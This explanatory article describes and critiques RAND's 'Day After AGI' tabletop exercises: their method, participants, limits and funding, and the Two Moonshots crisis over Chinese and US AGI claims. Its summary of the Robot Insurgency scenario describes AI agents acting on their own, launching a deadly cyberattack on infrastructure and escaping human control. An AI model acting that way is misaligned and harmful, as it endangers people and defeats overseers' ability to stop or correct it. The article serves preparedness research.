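# RAND's "Day After AGI" exercises: how US officials responded to simulated crises over artificial general intelligence

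## What the exercises are and where they came from

The "Day After AGI" exercises are two-hour simulations in which participants, including current and former US officials, act as the president's senior security advisers during an invented crisis over very advanced artificial intelligence (AI). RAND, a nonprofit research organisation in the United States, has run them since 2024. *Infinite Potential—Insights from the Robot Insurgency Scenario* (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2025) describes one of the crises. The advisers meet because a cyberattack has hit self-driving vehicles, drones, robots, and water and power systems across the country, and 26 people in Los Angeles are dead. An expert briefs them, but nobody can yet tell them who carried out the attack. They review options drafted by their staffs, some of them military, and must agree on a recommendation to the president. The story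 then jumps ahead a week, the attackers turn out to be AI programs acting on their own, and the advisers have to advise the president again.

### AGI, tabletop exercises and the Principals Committee

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that matches or exceeds humans across a wide range of cognitive tasks. Mitre and Predd use roughly this definition in *On the Geopolitics of AGI* and call the threshold "unknown, potentially unknowable".

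Most of the disagreement is about where that threshold lies. Under some of the definitions that Smith and colleagues describe, a system counts as AGI once it can do every intellectual task a human can do, at human level or better. Other definitions emphasize how fast a system could go on to reach superhuman ability. A system that could do everything a competent person does, but then stopped improving, would meet only the first standard. A system that surpassed the best human programmers and scientists might well meet the second, even if it failed the first because it still couldn't do some ordinary office task.

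Governments could have to act on a claim that nobody knows how to check. *Infinite Potential—Insights from the Two Moonshots Scenario* (Predd, Chessen and Smith, 2025) reports on a simulated crisis built around this problem, in which a leading US company announces that it has passed a performance threshold that it claims amounts to AGI, and asks for direct government support.

The "AGI" in the name of RAND's series is a loose label. The crises involve different levels of AI progress, and some would not strictly require AGI. The scenario in *Infinite Potential—Insights from the Viral Uplift Scenario* (Shenk, Chessen and colleagues, 2026) starts with an AI-generated virus, which would require a model to be very good at biology but not at everything else. Participants at a January 2026 meeting of lawmakers and experts, some of them from RAND, similarly broadly agreed that the risks of advanced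 AI do not depend on a single technological milestone, according to the Federation of American Scientists' *January 2026 AGI Global Risk* (2026). *Infinite Potential—Insights on Economic and Societal Impacts Across Two Scenarios* (Shenk, Girven and colleagues, 2026) still described AGI itself as hypothetical in November 2026.

A tabletop exercise is a guided discussion in which players take roles and decide how to respond to an invented crisis, set out in a written scenario. RAND often calls its exercises "games", though they have no winner. No computer model works out what the players' decisions would have led to, and in the Day After AGI series the story's second stage is written in advance. The organisers learn from what the players argued about, what they asked for and did not have, and where they got stuck. Smith and colleagues argue that this method suits problems whose structure nobody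 understands yet, because the players' discussion can help reveal which factors matter and how they are connected. It is much less suited to measuring how large any of those factors is, or how likely the crisis was.

In most runs, the players form a Principals Committee. The real Principals Committee is the cabinet-level committee of the National Security Council, which US presidents use to coordinate foreign and security policy. Its members run the departments and agencies that would have to carry out a decision, such as State, Treasury and Defense (which the government now also calls the Department of War). The National Security Advisor convenes the members, who work through options their staffs have prepared and send the president a recommendation, which the president can accept or reject.

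The committee is convenient to simulate because its members fit around one table, they represent departments with different interests, and their meetings are supposed to end in advice that a notetaker can write down. But Congress, the courts, state governors and AI companies have no seat on it, so they enter the discussion only if a player thinks of them or the scenario mentions them. The players also don't have to carry out what they recommend.

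### The "Day After" method

RAND used the "Day After" format long before it ran exercises on AGI. Its researchers had already used exercises called "The Day After . . ." to study the spread of nuclear weapons, how to counter it, and related questions for intelligence agencies. In 1995 they applied the format to what defence planners called information warfare, meaning attacks on, and through, the computer networks that armies and economies depend on.

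*Strategic Information Warfare* (Molander, Riddile and Wilson, 1996) gives the history. In January 1995 the US Secretary of Defense formed an executive board on information warfare. RAND's role was to supply a framework covering the main issues, their possible consequences and starting points for policy, and to try it out on people. Planners disagreed about how much the new technology would change war. It might be a minor addition that the United States would handle easily, or a grave threat to the country's military and society.

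The players were senior members of the national security community and representatives of telecommunications and information-systems companies. The scenario was set at the turn of the century, when Iran was in conflict with the United States and its allies and Saudi Arabia was under threat. RAND ran the exercise six times between January and June 1995, revising it along the way.

The scenario started as a regional war, but players soon also had to consider Saudi Arabia's own infrastructure, the long routes along which American forces would deploy, and the United States itself, where an attacker could reach networks as easily as in the Gulf. They worried that the country might not know when an attack was under way or who was behind it, since an accident, a system failure or a thrill-seeking hacker could look much the same. Some were prepared to mix domestic law enforcement with foreign intelligence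 to get better answers, but others strongly opposed this. Players broadly agreed that dramatic measures such as shutting down an infrastructure would not work as a defence, and some doubted that anyone could do it in the middle of a crisis. They also widely agreed that the federal government first needed to put someone in charge, in the Executive Office of the President.

The 1995 series also shows some of the method's limits. Molander and colleagues looked for a strong consensus on how serious the threat was and did not find one. They noticed that players' views of the problem almost always shifted during an exercise, which matched the researchers' own experience. The more time the researchers spent on the subject, the more hard problems they saw for which nobody had a concrete solution or, in some cases, even a good idea of where to begin.

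The players may have been learning about a danger they had underrated. Working through a crisis written to be challenging may also have made that kind of crisis seem more pressing, whether or not it is. Both explanations are probably true to some degree, but six runs with no comparison group cannot show how much each contributed. The same doubt applies to the AI exercises.

A related problem is that recommendations can begin as ideas RAND gave the players. One idea from the 1995 series was a "minimum essential information infrastructure", a basic set of systems, procedures, laws and tax incentives that would keep the country running through a sophisticated attack. Players found it very attractive, though they were unsure how to achieve it, and Molander and colleagues recommended a feasibility study. But RAND had put the idea into the exercise. It may have been a good idea, but players' approval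 of an option they were given is weaker evidence than several groups coming up with it independently. The AI exercises also give players ready-made courses of action.

RAND kept most of the format when it turned to AI. Smith and colleagues write that they patterned the exercises on the earlier model, in which a facilitator leads a group with relevant experience through a crisis written in advance. The same scenario is run repeatedly with different people and revised slightly along the way. The reasons for using the format are similar too. In 1995 the subject was new and in places technically difficult, especially for policymakers, and the exercises were a quick way to teach them the basics while finding out what they thought. Much the same is true of advanced AI. The AI exercises also revisit the problem of working out who is behind an attack. In the Robot Insurgency scenario, players don't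 know at first who launched the cyberattack.

Unlike the 1995 series, which explored one conflict, the AI series uses many separate crises. RAND also designed the AI version to take two hours and require no preparation, so that it could reach many kinds of people. This leaves players little time to question the scenario's premises or work out any option in detail. The 1995 exercises supported a Pentagon board that had a use for the results, whereas RAND started the AI series on its own initiative.

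*Insights from table-top exercises in Europe on AI safety and cyber misuse* (Shamir, van Soest and colleagues, 2026) describes exercises that also used this method, with senior officials in Germany, the Netherlands and France playing members of a national cabinet.

### From an initiative to a center

RAND launched its Geopolitics of AGI Initiative in December 2023 and brought in technologists, strategists, diplomats, economists and philosophers. Mitre and Predd give its guiding question as "How should the U.S. government respond to the potential emergence of AGI?" They accept that the timing and consequences are uncertain. Still, they argue for working on the question because if researchers assume AGI isn't coming and it does come, the country will have no earlier thinking to draw on. That is a reason to prepare even if AGI seems fairly unlikely, but it doesn't establish how much preparation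 is justified or which of the many possible crises to prepare for.

The initiative was still part of the Technology and Security Policy Center in September 2025, when it and the University of Pennsylvania's Perry World House published the papers in RAND's *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (2025). By October it had become a separate center, the Center for the Geopolitics of Artificial General Intelligence. Its researchers run the exercises and also write analytical papers, including one on five national security problems that AGI could create.

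RAND funds the exercises from its operating income and from gifts. For the Robot Insurgency work, Smith and colleagues name donors including Open Philanthropy, Good Ventures, Longview and Jaan Tallinn, who also fund much other work on the dangers of advanced AI. RAND states in *Center for the Geopolitics of AGI*, its public description of the center, that donors do not influence its findings or recommendations.

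The center runs exercises rather than simply writing papers because Smith and colleagues expect AGI policy to develop through crises and specific incidents that force a response. They think the US government is unlikely to deal with AGI mainly by making policy ahead of time, because the effects could be very large but nobody can say in advance what form they will take. Governments can still plan for crises whose details they don't know. An exercise simulates such a crisis before one happens, so the organisers can see what information, tools and plans the group looks for.

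A government might legislate before anything goes wrong, but an exercise that opens with a disaster can't reveal much about how well that would have worked. RAND does ask some groups to look back from the crisis and consider what could have prevented it. Still, the exercises mostly produce advice about responding, because that is the players' main task.

### The size of the series and the published reports

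RAND runs the exercises through a platform called Infinite Potential. In October 2025 Girven, a member of the RAND team, counted 52 runs over the previous year, each using one of nine scenarios, and more than 1,400 player hours. At two hours a run, that is about 13 or 14 players each time. Player hours measure time in the room, not how many different people took part or how many of them had ever held a government post. *"Day After" AGI Games*, a RAND web page from 2026, puts the total at "hundreds" of simulations, for policymakers, industry leaders, academics and international partners.

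RAND publishes after-action reports, organised by scenario, that summarise what players said. The European exercises use the same method but belong to a separate programme, which RAND Europe ran with the UK AI Security Institute and the Canadian institute Mila.

| Scenario | Report | Published | Runs | Subject |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two Moonshots | Predd and colleagues | 14 October 2025 | 6 | China starts a $200 billion programme to reach AGI within a year; a US company then claims to have got there |
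| Robot Insurgency | Smith and colleagues | 22 October 2025 | 4 | A cyberattack of unknown origin turns out to be the work of AI agents that nobody controls |
| Viral Uplift | Shenk and colleagues | 6 April 2026 | 10 | An AI-generated virus escapes and causes a pandemic, while others race to get similar weapons |
| European cyber crisis | Shamir and colleagues | 1 July 2026 | 3 | Criminals exploit a government-backed AI model for cyberattacks |
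| Economic Crisis; Business and Civil Society | Shenk, Girven and colleagues | 16 November 2026 | 26 | Advanced AI disrupts jobs, the economy and society |

RAND also reported separately on the Business and Civil Society scenario, in which players act as business and civil society leaders. It had done so by 14 April 2026, when the discussion site Society Speaks posted a description in *Infinite Potential—Insights from the Business and Civil Society Scenario* (2026).

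The five reports in the table cover 49 runs, 46 of them from the main series. If "hundreds" means at least two hundred, the reports cover less than a quarter of the runs RAND has held. More than half of the 49 are in the report on economic and social disruption, and only four are in the report on AI agents that escape control.

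## How an exercise is run and how its notes become findings

In their report on the four Robot Insurgency runs, Smith and colleagues explain how RAND stages an exercise and turns the discussion into findings. The other scenarios follow much the same procedure.

### Two hours, two turns

Ten to 16 players take part, and in a Principals Committee run the facilitator plays the National Security Advisor. Players speak for the interests and responsibilities of their office, but they don't have to imitate anyone who has held it. A player representing the Treasury should worry about banks and markets, but may take a position that no actual Treasury secretary would. Some groups have no government roles, and RAND asks them to respond from their own experience.

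The first turn opens with a briefing in which a subject-matter expert presents intelligence reports and public information about the crisis, and players can ask clarifying questions. The facilitator then leads a discussion of what the United States should try to achieve, what it could do, and what might result. The ready-made courses of action also influence the discussion. In Robot Insurgency, for example, the fictional government is already considering a shutdown of digital systems and military action against suspected states when the players start talking.

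In the second turn, the scenario advances regardless of what the players recommended, and the situation usually gets worse. The group then has another briefing and discussion. The facilitator finishes by asking the players to look back at their early choices.

Looking back helps players find decisions that would be hard to reverse if their first guess about the cause were wrong. But hindsight is a poor way to judge whether a decision was sensible given what players knew at the time. In Robot Insurgency, anyone who favoured confronting China looks rash once the players learn that AI agents launched the attack, though the same recommendation might have looked far-sighted if RAND had made China the culprit.

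Some groups, including at least two in Robot Insurgency, also "backcast", RAND's word for asking what could have prevented the crisis. Futures researchers usually use the word for something more hopeful. The proceedings of a June 2024 workshop, published by RAND (2025), define backcasting as imagining a future people want and describing paths that could lead there. Players in the exercises work backwards from a disaster, so they tend to produce ways of stopping that disaster, which may or may not help with a different one.

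With 12 players, each would get only ten minutes to speak, even if the briefings and the facilitator took no time. That is enough to object to an option or ask for a missing fact, but not much more.

### A near future in which little but AI has changed

RAND sets the exercises 12 to 18 months ahead. Players assume that technology, geopolitics and national politics are otherwise about the same as today, and that the country's weak points are too, except where the scenario specifies a change. (The Robot Insurgency scenario falls a little outside the rule. RAND first ran it in spring 2025, and its story takes place in late 2025 or early 2026.)

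Smith and colleagues chose a near date because AI is improving quickly and they wanted to explore what a crisis might look like if it came soon. A near date also lets players reason about agencies, allies and laws they already know, instead of having to learn an invented world in a few minutes.

The disadvantage of RAND's rule is that AI advances in the scenario while most defenses against it stay as they are today. By the time AI agents could spread through networks worldwide, defenders would probably have better AI tools too, and governments might have learned from smaller incidents. Players have neither of these advantages unless the scenario provides them. So when a group concludes that current tools can't cope with the AI in the scenario, that conclusion follows partly from the premise. I don't think this makes the premise unreasonable, since a sudden jump in AI capabilities is one of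 the cases a government should prepare for, but it does make the players' lack of tools less surprising.

### Who plays

RAND chooses players for their careers, institutional experience and knowledge. For the Robot Insurgency runs, the team started with officials whose current or most recent office dealt significantly with AI policy. It then added officials from agencies with national security duties that AGI might affect, policymakers who had shown an interest in AI and worked on it, and people recommended by earlier invitees or RAND's own AI policy experts. The serving officials came from the departments of War, State, Treasury and Commerce and from the intelligence community. Most were civil servants, with some political appointees and several military officials. The former officials included deputy secretaries, who rank just below the cabinet members that the players portray.

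The team mixed AI specialists with policymakers who had no technical background, because a real crisis would involve both. But this way of recruiting favours people who already find AI important. An official who thinks AGI is a distraction is less likely to come to RAND's attention, and probably less likely to accept an invitation.

Analysts from RAND, universities and think tanks filled many of the other seats. Smith and colleagues give the numbers for each run, to which the totals here are added:

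| Players | Run 1 | Run 2 | Run 3 | Run 4 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Current or former US government principals | 1 | 3 | 0 | 3 | 7 |
| Current or former US government staff | 1 | 0 | 1 | 8 | 10 |
| Senior analysts, from RAND or elsewhere | 10 | 6 | 2 | 0 | 18 |
| Junior analysts, from RAND or elsewhere | 2 | 4 | 9 | 0 | 15 |
| All players | 14 | 13 | 12 | 11 | 50 |

Only 17 of the 50 players were current or former officials. Eleven of them played in run 4, the only group made up wholly of officials. The other three runs had six officials among their 39 players, and run 3 had one official and nine junior analysts. The figures combine current and former officials, so they don't show how many players held a government post at the time.

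This makes "officials said" a risky way to describe the results. Smith and colleagues accurately write "participants", but readers can easily picture officials because the players act as a cabinet committee. A point that came up in all four runs also came up in the group of officials, but a point that came up in two is harder to interpret. For example, the need for plans to communicate with the public came up in two runs, which Smith and colleagues don't identify. The groups included three officials among 26 players if those were runs 1 and 3, but 14 among 24 if they were runs 2 and 4.

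How much this matters depends on the claim. An analyst may be as good as an official at spotting a problem with an option, and may know more about AI. Officials are more likely to know what their departments can legally do, how long it takes and whether a plan already exists. A junior analyst who believes the government has no plan for some emergency could be right, but often wouldn't have the information to know.

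The mix of participants varies across RAND's other exercises. Shenk and colleagues drew on 119 senior officials, analysts and subject-matter experts for the ten Viral Uplift runs, or about 12 a run. In May 2026 RAND took part in a retreat in California with Sunnylands that brought together senior security officials from six federal agencies, congressional staff, researchers and leaders of AI companies, and included a "cyber surprise" exercise (Sunnylands, 2026). The phrase "officials said" fits the European exercises much better, since Shamir and colleagues report that each of the three groups consisted of 15 to 20 senior officials.

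### From notes to findings

A notetaker records each discussion, looking for key issues, government capabilities and playbooks. Key issues are the judgments or uncertainties on which players' recommendations depended. Government capabilities are tools, skills or institutions that players wanted the government to have. Playbooks are advance plans for who does what in a given kind of crisis. The notes include what players ask for outright and what their discussion implies would be useful. RAND analysts who watched the exercise later review the notes from all the runs and decide what to report in each category.

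In every run of Robot Insurgency, players doubted that the government could shut down networked machines on a large scale, and they wanted to know whether it could switch off only the riskiest ones. Smith and colleagues list this as a key issue. They infer that the government would need to know which machines are in use, be able to work with the companies responsible for them, and perhaps have shutdown switches built in. The report also lists targeted shutdown as a government capability and as a playbook, so its seven key issues, seven main capabilities and five playbooks overlap.

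The scenario had also presented a shutdown as an option before discussion began, so it is not very surprising that all four groups discussed one. Their doubts about whether it would work are more informative. By contrast, Smith and colleagues write that players in two runs "chose to discuss" how the public might react, which suggests that the players raised this topic themselves.

Smith and colleagues often give the number of runs in which a point came up, but not the number of players who agreed with it, so "many participants" might mean a large majority or a talkative minority. Their report doesn't describe having two analysts review the notes separately to see whether they reached the same findings, and it doesn't include the notes. Readers therefore can't check how much of a finding came from the players and how much from the analysts' interpretation.

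This reliance on judgment is common in the field. Gruetzemacher, Avin and colleagues (2024) drew their conclusions about Intelligence Rising, another AI exercise, from the experiences of people who had facilitated 43 games over four years. Facilitators notice things that are missing from a written record. But they can also remember games more readily when those games fitted their expectations, and running more games doesn't necessarily correct for that.

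RAND words some takeaways as predictions, although the evidence for them is what players said. Shenk, Girven and colleagues head one "Labor displacement could overwhelm existing safety nets" because players in nearly every run warned about very rapid job losses. The players may be right, but their warnings are what people from government, business and civil society expected when they faced a scenario about economic disruption, not an estimate of how many people would lose their jobs.

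RAND's research questions also shape the results. Smith and colleagues ask which issues players were trying to make sense of, which capabilities they wished they had, and which playbooks someone needs to write. The last two questions are about gaps. Even a well-prepared government would list many, because players in a sufficiently hard crisis will always wish for something they lack.

RAND does not ask players a matching question about which existing plans they used and found adequate. The report does mention some existing resources. For example, players used the Department of Homeland Security's list of critical infrastructure sectors as a first guide to what to protect, and then wanted more detail. A long list of gaps would be more informative if RAND also asked every group what it already had that worked.

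### What a policy game can establish

Smith and colleagues cite Edward Parson's chapter "What Can You Learn from a Game?" (1996) to support using games on problems that nobody understands well. A post on the blog A Horse of Peas, *Parson: What Can you Learn from a Game?* (2007), summarises the four uses of games that the chapter considers. Parson found games unsuitable for most experiments because researchers can't repeat a complex game under controlled conditions. He also doubted that games were a good way to teach decision makers the essentials of a problem, since the designers would have to understand those essentials better than the players do. He thought games were most valuable for prompting new ideas. He also thought they had promise for combining technical knowledge with political and economic knowledge, though few people had tried that.

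His doubt about teaching applies to the Day After AGI exercises, which RAND offers partly as preparation for policymakers. Nobody knows what an AGI crisis would look like, so players could become too attached to the one they played through. The blog's author is more optimistic and suggests that a game can be worthwhile just because it makes a decision maker pay attention to a neglected threat, but admits that this only works if the designers have assessed the threat correctly.

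Parson's positive case is stronger. In *How Should We Study Global Environmental Problems?* (1996), he argued that exercises of this kind suit new issues whose basic character is unclear and whose outcomes depend heavily on how other people and governments behave. AGI fits that description well. One of his examples, from the strategist Thomas Schelling, is an exercise about a Soviet invasion of northern Iran. A military planner taking part realised that Tehran had ten times as much usable jet fuel as planners had thought, because households there cooked with kerosene, which can substitute for jet fuel.

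A single exercise was enough to produce that insight, and anyone could check it afterwards. The most reliable results of the Day After AGI exercises are similar. Robot Insurgency players, for example, noticed that preparing to confront China would get in the way of asking for its help. A reader can examine the conflict between those two options without knowing how many players mentioned it or whether they were officials. Someone can also investigate a question that a group couldn't answer, such as who has the authority to shut down a data center.

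Schwabe (1994), in *An Introduction to Analytic Gaming*, similarly writes that gaming is "not a solution method" and that a good game increases understanding. An exercise can help a government find the questions it should work on, but choosing among the answers takes other research, such as legal analysis, engineering tests or cost estimates.

The exercises are much weaker evidence of how often real officials would choose a particular action. If only half of all possible groups would recommend an action, all four groups would still recommend it by chance one time in 16. That calculation also assumes RAND picked the groups at random, which it did not. Counting the 50 players separately doesn't solve the problem of having only four groups, because people in the same room persuade and defer to each other.

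A single committee also can't show how an adversary would respond. In another of Parson's examples, a 1990 simulation of planned changes to Britain's health service, players who bought health care came under budget pressure and pushed hospitals to lower the quality of care, a problem the designers could then plan for. This result came from people with different interests reacting to one another. In the main Day After AGI format, nobody plays China or the AI company as a party with its own goals and the power to surprise the committee. Players can predict what Beijing would do, but the exercise doesn't test their predictions.

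### Differences between runs and the missing comparison

RAND made small changes to the scenario and its courses of action between runs. This is sensible if the aim is to find good questions, since a facilitator who notices that an option confuses everyone should fix it, but it makes the runs harder to compare. If the officials in run 4 argued differently from the junior analysts in run 3, the reason could be differences in experience, the revised wording or the personalities in the room.

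Like the 1995 series, the exercises lack a comparison group, which makes it hard to separate the effect of the crisis from the effects of the courses of action RAND offered and the views players already held. RAND could give similar players the same briefing and ask for written advice without role-play, or vary the courses of action while keeping the rest of the scenario fixed. It could also have players write down a recommendation before and after the discussion.

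Parson gives two further reasons for caution. Designers can bias an exercise through their choice of players, unintentional hints, and what they treat as relevant. Exercises are also vivid, so people tend to put too much confidence in the lessons they draw. In one case he cites, the director of a US Air Force war game concluded that the United States could use nuclear weapons against selected military targets, and force concessions from the Soviet Union, without starting a general nuclear war, a far stronger conclusion than one game could support.

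His main remedy is a long, critical debriefing, in which players question whether the problem was realistic and whether their conclusions would hold outside the exercise. The Day After AGI format has a shorter version, in which players reassess their own responses at the end of the second turn. Smith and colleagues describe no separate stage for criticising the scenario. Adding one would take up limited time in a two-hour exercise, but it would probably be worth it, especially with officials who know which parts of the story don't match how their departments work.

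### RAND's replies, peer review and funding

RAND's basic reply to these criticisms is that the goal of the exercises is, in Girven's words, "not prediction but preparedness". On this view, it doesn't matter much that the players are not a representative sample. Smith and colleagues wanted a broad range of people because nobody knows which kinds of experience will be relevant to AGI, and a varied group is more likely to notice things that similar people would miss. This is a good defence of using the exercises to generate ideas, but it doesn't support claims about what the US government would do.

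Smith and colleagues call their report an initial view and write that its list of capabilities and playbooks is not exhaustive. They put off judging which policies are best until RAND has analysed enough runs. They also plan to repeat the Robot Insurgency scenario with changes, such as giving players a fast way to identify the attacker or a draft playbook to criticise. If RAND kept the rest of the scenario the same, and groups with the extra tool reached better-supported recommendations than similar groups without it, this would be some evidence that the tool is worth building.

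Girven makes larger claims, writing that each run "adds data" to a growing empirical base and that the exercises show how the quality of decisions changes as technology speeds up. The runs do add notes, which can be useful. But the procedure that Smith and colleagues describe doesn't set a standard for what counts as a good decision, or vary the speed of events while holding other things constant. RAND would need to do both to measure how speed affects the quality of decisions.

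RAND says that all its research reports undergo rigorous peer review. In the Robot Insurgency report, Smith and colleagues thank two reviewers they describe as colleagues, Mike Decker and Emily Yoder. Reviewers can catch overstatement and ask whether a conclusion follows from the evidence. They are less able to catch a mistake in the notes, or a remark an analyst misunderstood, unless they attended the exercise.

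Smith and colleagues also list DALHAP Investments, Ergo Impact, Founders Pledge and the Swedish foundation Charlottes och Fredriks Stiftelse as having made or recommended gifts. Shenk, Girven and colleagues say RAND's long-term investment fund also helped pay for their later report on economic and social disruption.

There is no sign that a donor changed a finding. Money could have more influence on which subjects get studied, and RAND's assurance about findings and recommendations doesn't cover that. Donors who worry about AI catastrophes have an obvious reason to support a team that studies them, and they can do so without asking it to change its findings. Smith and colleagues say they emphasised loss of control, in which people can't reliably stop an AI system that acts against their intentions, because the potential harm is so large. That is a reasonable basis for choosing a scenario,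 but the number of exercises RAND runs on a danger isn't evidence of how likely it is.

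## When advanced AI arrives suddenly in China or the United States

RAND based two of its scenarios on the possibility that China gets ahead of the United States in AI. In Two Moonshots, China is trying to reach AGI and nobody knows whether it will succeed. In Cyber Surprise, China already has an AI system that American defences can't match.

### The Two Moonshots crisis

Two Moonshots opens with reports from US intelligence agencies that the Chinese Communist Party has decided to spend $200 billion on a programme to reach AGI within 12 months. In the second turn, a leading US company claims to have reached AGI and asks for government support. Predd and colleagues summarise six runs, which would have involved 60 to 96 people at the usual size of ten to 16 players.

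Girven describes the first turn slightly differently, with China announcing the programme. The version with intelligence reports is probably right, because it comes from the after-action report. A public announcement could be a boast or propaganda, which is less likely with a decision that US agencies uncovered. But the agencies might have misread that decision, and the committee couldn't discuss it openly without revealing how the United States found out.

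China has state-backed work on AGI, on a more modest scale. SCSP (2025), a US think tank that studies technology competition, counted at least two national programmes that openly aim to achieve it. The Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence focuses on fundamental research and training talent. The Beijing Institute for General Artificial Intelligence works on safe and controllable systems and draws heavily on cognitive science and neuroscience. Xi Jinping, China's leader, has said the country needs to lead the world in AI by 2030. The United States had no explicitly named national AGI programme when SCSP wrote, and it suggested that the most ambitious American effort might be a $2 billion one announced more than six years earlier. RAND's fictional programme has 100 times that budget and one year to succeed.

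### Claims that the players couldn't check

In both turns, players had to decide whether to believe a technical claim. China's 12-month timetable implied that its researchers already had a good idea of how to build AGI and mostly lacked money and hardware. The US company made its claim explicitly while asking for help.

China's timetable for building AGI is a prediction, so no test of an existing system could settle it. Analysts could find out how many advanced chips the programme can obtain, how much electricity its sites use, who works there, and how good China's best models already are. This would help them rule out an attempt that is obviously too small. But they still wouldn't know whether a large attempt would work, because nobody knows how much computing power or how many new ideas AGI requires.

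The company's system exists, so outsiders could test it. They would first need to check that it passed the threshold, preferably with problems the company had never seen. They would then have to decide whether passing the threshold amounts to AGI, and more testing can't settle that if the committee's members define AGI differently. The company wants public support, so it has a reason to choose a threshold its system can pass.

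If the committee believed a false claim, it might spend heavily on one company, or alarm China into speeding up, over a system that turned out to be much less capable than advertised. If it dismissed a true claim, it could leave an extremely valuable system with whatever security the company happened to have, and lose weeks of preparation. Waiting when unsure carries roughly the same risks as dismissing the claim, because officials who thought the claim was false would do much the same thing.

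Predd and colleagues report that the players focused on understanding advanced AI development in the United States and abroad, and on building the government capacity to do so. Girven writes that the themes common to the six runs included credible technical verification, rapid analysis of AI threats, ways of working with leading AI companies, and the ability to act quickly.

It's hard to verify carefully and also act very fast. Running a set of prepared tests might take days, but working out what a new system can do in the hands of a skilled team could take months. A committee could reduce this conflict by starting with steps that are cheap and easy to undo. For example, it could send testers to the company and help guard the system against theft, but hold back large subsidies until the first results came in. This works less well for the Chinese programme, because American testers have no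 access to it and a year may pass before anyone can tell whether the timetable was realistic.

Officials would also be better prepared if they had been following the technology before the crisis. At the January 2026 meeting described by the Federation of American Scientists, participants, including Representatives Bill Foster and Ted Lieu, discussed what warning signs might indicate a transition towards more general-purpose and autonomous AI. Officials could compare a sudden announcement with a record of such signs. A company's claim of AGI would deserve more attention if its models had been improving steadily on the government's own tests.

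The second turn should also make the Chinese timetable in the first look less far-fetched, because if the US company is right, AGI is possible with present-day technology. But China would no longer be on course to get there first. Players who had been worrying about a Chinese lead would have to consider how to protect an American one, and what Chinese leaders might do if they also believed the company.

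### What the government could offer AI companies

Players debated which bottlenecks were holding AI companies back. They often advocated capital investment and looser energy regulation. They also saw opportunities to give companies access to proprietary, sensitive, and even classified data held by the government.

The right offer depends on what the company lacks. The government can provide capital quickly if it has the authority and the money, but capital doesn't help much if the company is short of chips or electricity. Looser energy rules can address a shortage of electricity, but slowly, because power stations and transmission lines usually take years to build. They would do little to counter a rival expected to succeed within 12 months, unless they let companies use existing power supplies that the rules had kept from them. They make more sense if players expected the competition to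 continue long after the deadline.

Data could, in theory, move faster than either. Government records might help a company adapt a general system to intelligence analysis, weapons maintenance or disease surveillance, where little public data exists. It's less clear that they would help anyone reach AGI. A model can reproduce parts of its training data, so if that data is classified, the government might have to treat the trained model as secret too. The company would then need cleared staff and separate facilities, and couldn't use that version in its public products.

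A subsidy is hard to justify for a company that has just claimed AGI. If the claim is true, private investors should be eager to fund the company's next steps. The government would then have the strongest case for offering what investors can't, such as protection from foreign spies, permission to build quickly, or secret information about threats. If the claim is false, the government would be spending money because of a mistake, which is another reason to test the system before deciding what to offer.

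The government could also ask for something in return. Players emphasised building a framework for the government and the companies to work together as the technology became more powerful. Such a framework could settle beforehand which officials may examine a new system, what security the company must have, and when it must report a major advance. Without one, the committee would have to negotiate these terms during a crisis with a company that knows far more about the system. The company would have most of the bargaining power, particularly if players thought China was close behind.

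A co-author of the Two Moonshots report had already argued publicly about what a large American programme should look like. In November 2024 the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, recommended an AGI programme modelled on the Manhattan Project, the secret wartime effort to build the atomic bomb. In *Beyond a Manhattan Project for Artificial General Intelligence*, Chessen and Martell (2025) objected that this model was too narrow. They preferred the Apollo programme, which they describe as a whole-of-society initiative. They consider American leadership in AGI vital to the country's economy and security.

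The disagreement matters for the company in the second turn. Under the Manhattan model, the government would probably take control of the work and keep it secret. Under the Apollo model, it would set a goal and draw on many companies, universities and agencies, which would spread the benefits more widely but make secrets harder to keep. A scenario about competing "moonshots" makes it easy to think of a large national programme, though Chessen's position doesn't show that the scenario pushed players towards either model.

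### The dispute over first-mover advantage

Predd and colleagues attribute much of the disagreement over recommendations to a few earlier judgments. One was whether the first country to reach AGI would gain a lasting first-mover advantage. Players debated exactly how the United States would be worse off if China reached AGI before an American company did. They wanted the government to be able to assess quickly whether AGI gives a durable advantage and what long-term benefits might come from using it.

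A lead in AGI might last because AGI could help build better AI. A country that developed it a few months early could put the equivalent of many thousands of extra researchers to work on the next system, which might widen its lead. That country might also turn AGI into a decisive weapon before anyone else could respond, a possibility that Jim Mitre of RAND raised in Senate testimony reported by The Washington Times (2025).

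The case against a lasting lead is that rivals learn and steal from each other, and knowing that something can be done makes it easier to do. Powerful technology also takes time to use, because armies have to buy equipment and retrain, and companies have to reorganise. The United States was the only country with nuclear weapons from 1945 until the Soviet Union tested one in 1949, and those four years didn't give it lasting control over Soviet policy. The analogy isn't exact, because AGI might help design its own successors and an atomic bomb can't. The main question is whether AGI would speed up its own improvement enough to keep the leader ahead despite copying, theft and slow institutions, and players couldn't settle this in two hours.

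A player's definition of AGI affected the answer. Smith and colleagues refer readers to a scale from Google DeepMind researchers that grades AI systems by how well they perform and how general they are. A "competent" general system does at least as well as the median skilled adult across a wide range of mental tasks, while a "superhuman" one outperforms everybody. If the US company has built a competent system, it has something like a huge supply of ordinary professionals. The economic effects could be enormous, but they would take time, and a competitor six months behind might still catch up. If the system is superhuman, six months could be enough for discoveries that no human team can follow.

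The definition therefore affected how much time players thought they had, which in turn shaped their recommendations. Players who expected a first-mover advantage wanted a more aggressive response, which would require the government to bypass its traditional processes. These could include departmental and legal reviews, ordinary contracting rules, or the slow process of getting money from Congress.

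Those processes are slow partly because they give people a chance to object. An engineer at the Department of Energy might notice that the company's threshold means less than it seems to, and a Treasury official might ask why investors won't pay. So the players who wanted to move fastest would have removed some of the checks on the judgment that made speed seem necessary. Moving fast could still be right if the lead would be permanent, since a mistaken subsidy would do much less harm than permanent inferiority. But that argument depends heavily on how likely a permanent lead is, and nobody in the room had a good estimate.

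Belief in a first-mover advantage also made players take more seriously some options that could undermine stability between the United States and China. If Chinese leaders thought the United States was about to gain a permanent advantage, they would have a reason to act while they still could, for example by sabotaging the company. American leaders who expected this would have a reason to move first. Both sides could make conflict more likely even if they were acting defensively. RAND's *A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence* uses a formal model to analyse the incentives to race.

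Players also disagreed about how dangerous AGI would be to humanity, regardless of who built it. Those who worried more about falling behind than about threats to humanity recommended countering China's progress or accelerating America's. Those who emphasised safety were willing to give up some of the American lead to reach an understanding with China, short of an alliance, for the sake of longer-term human security.

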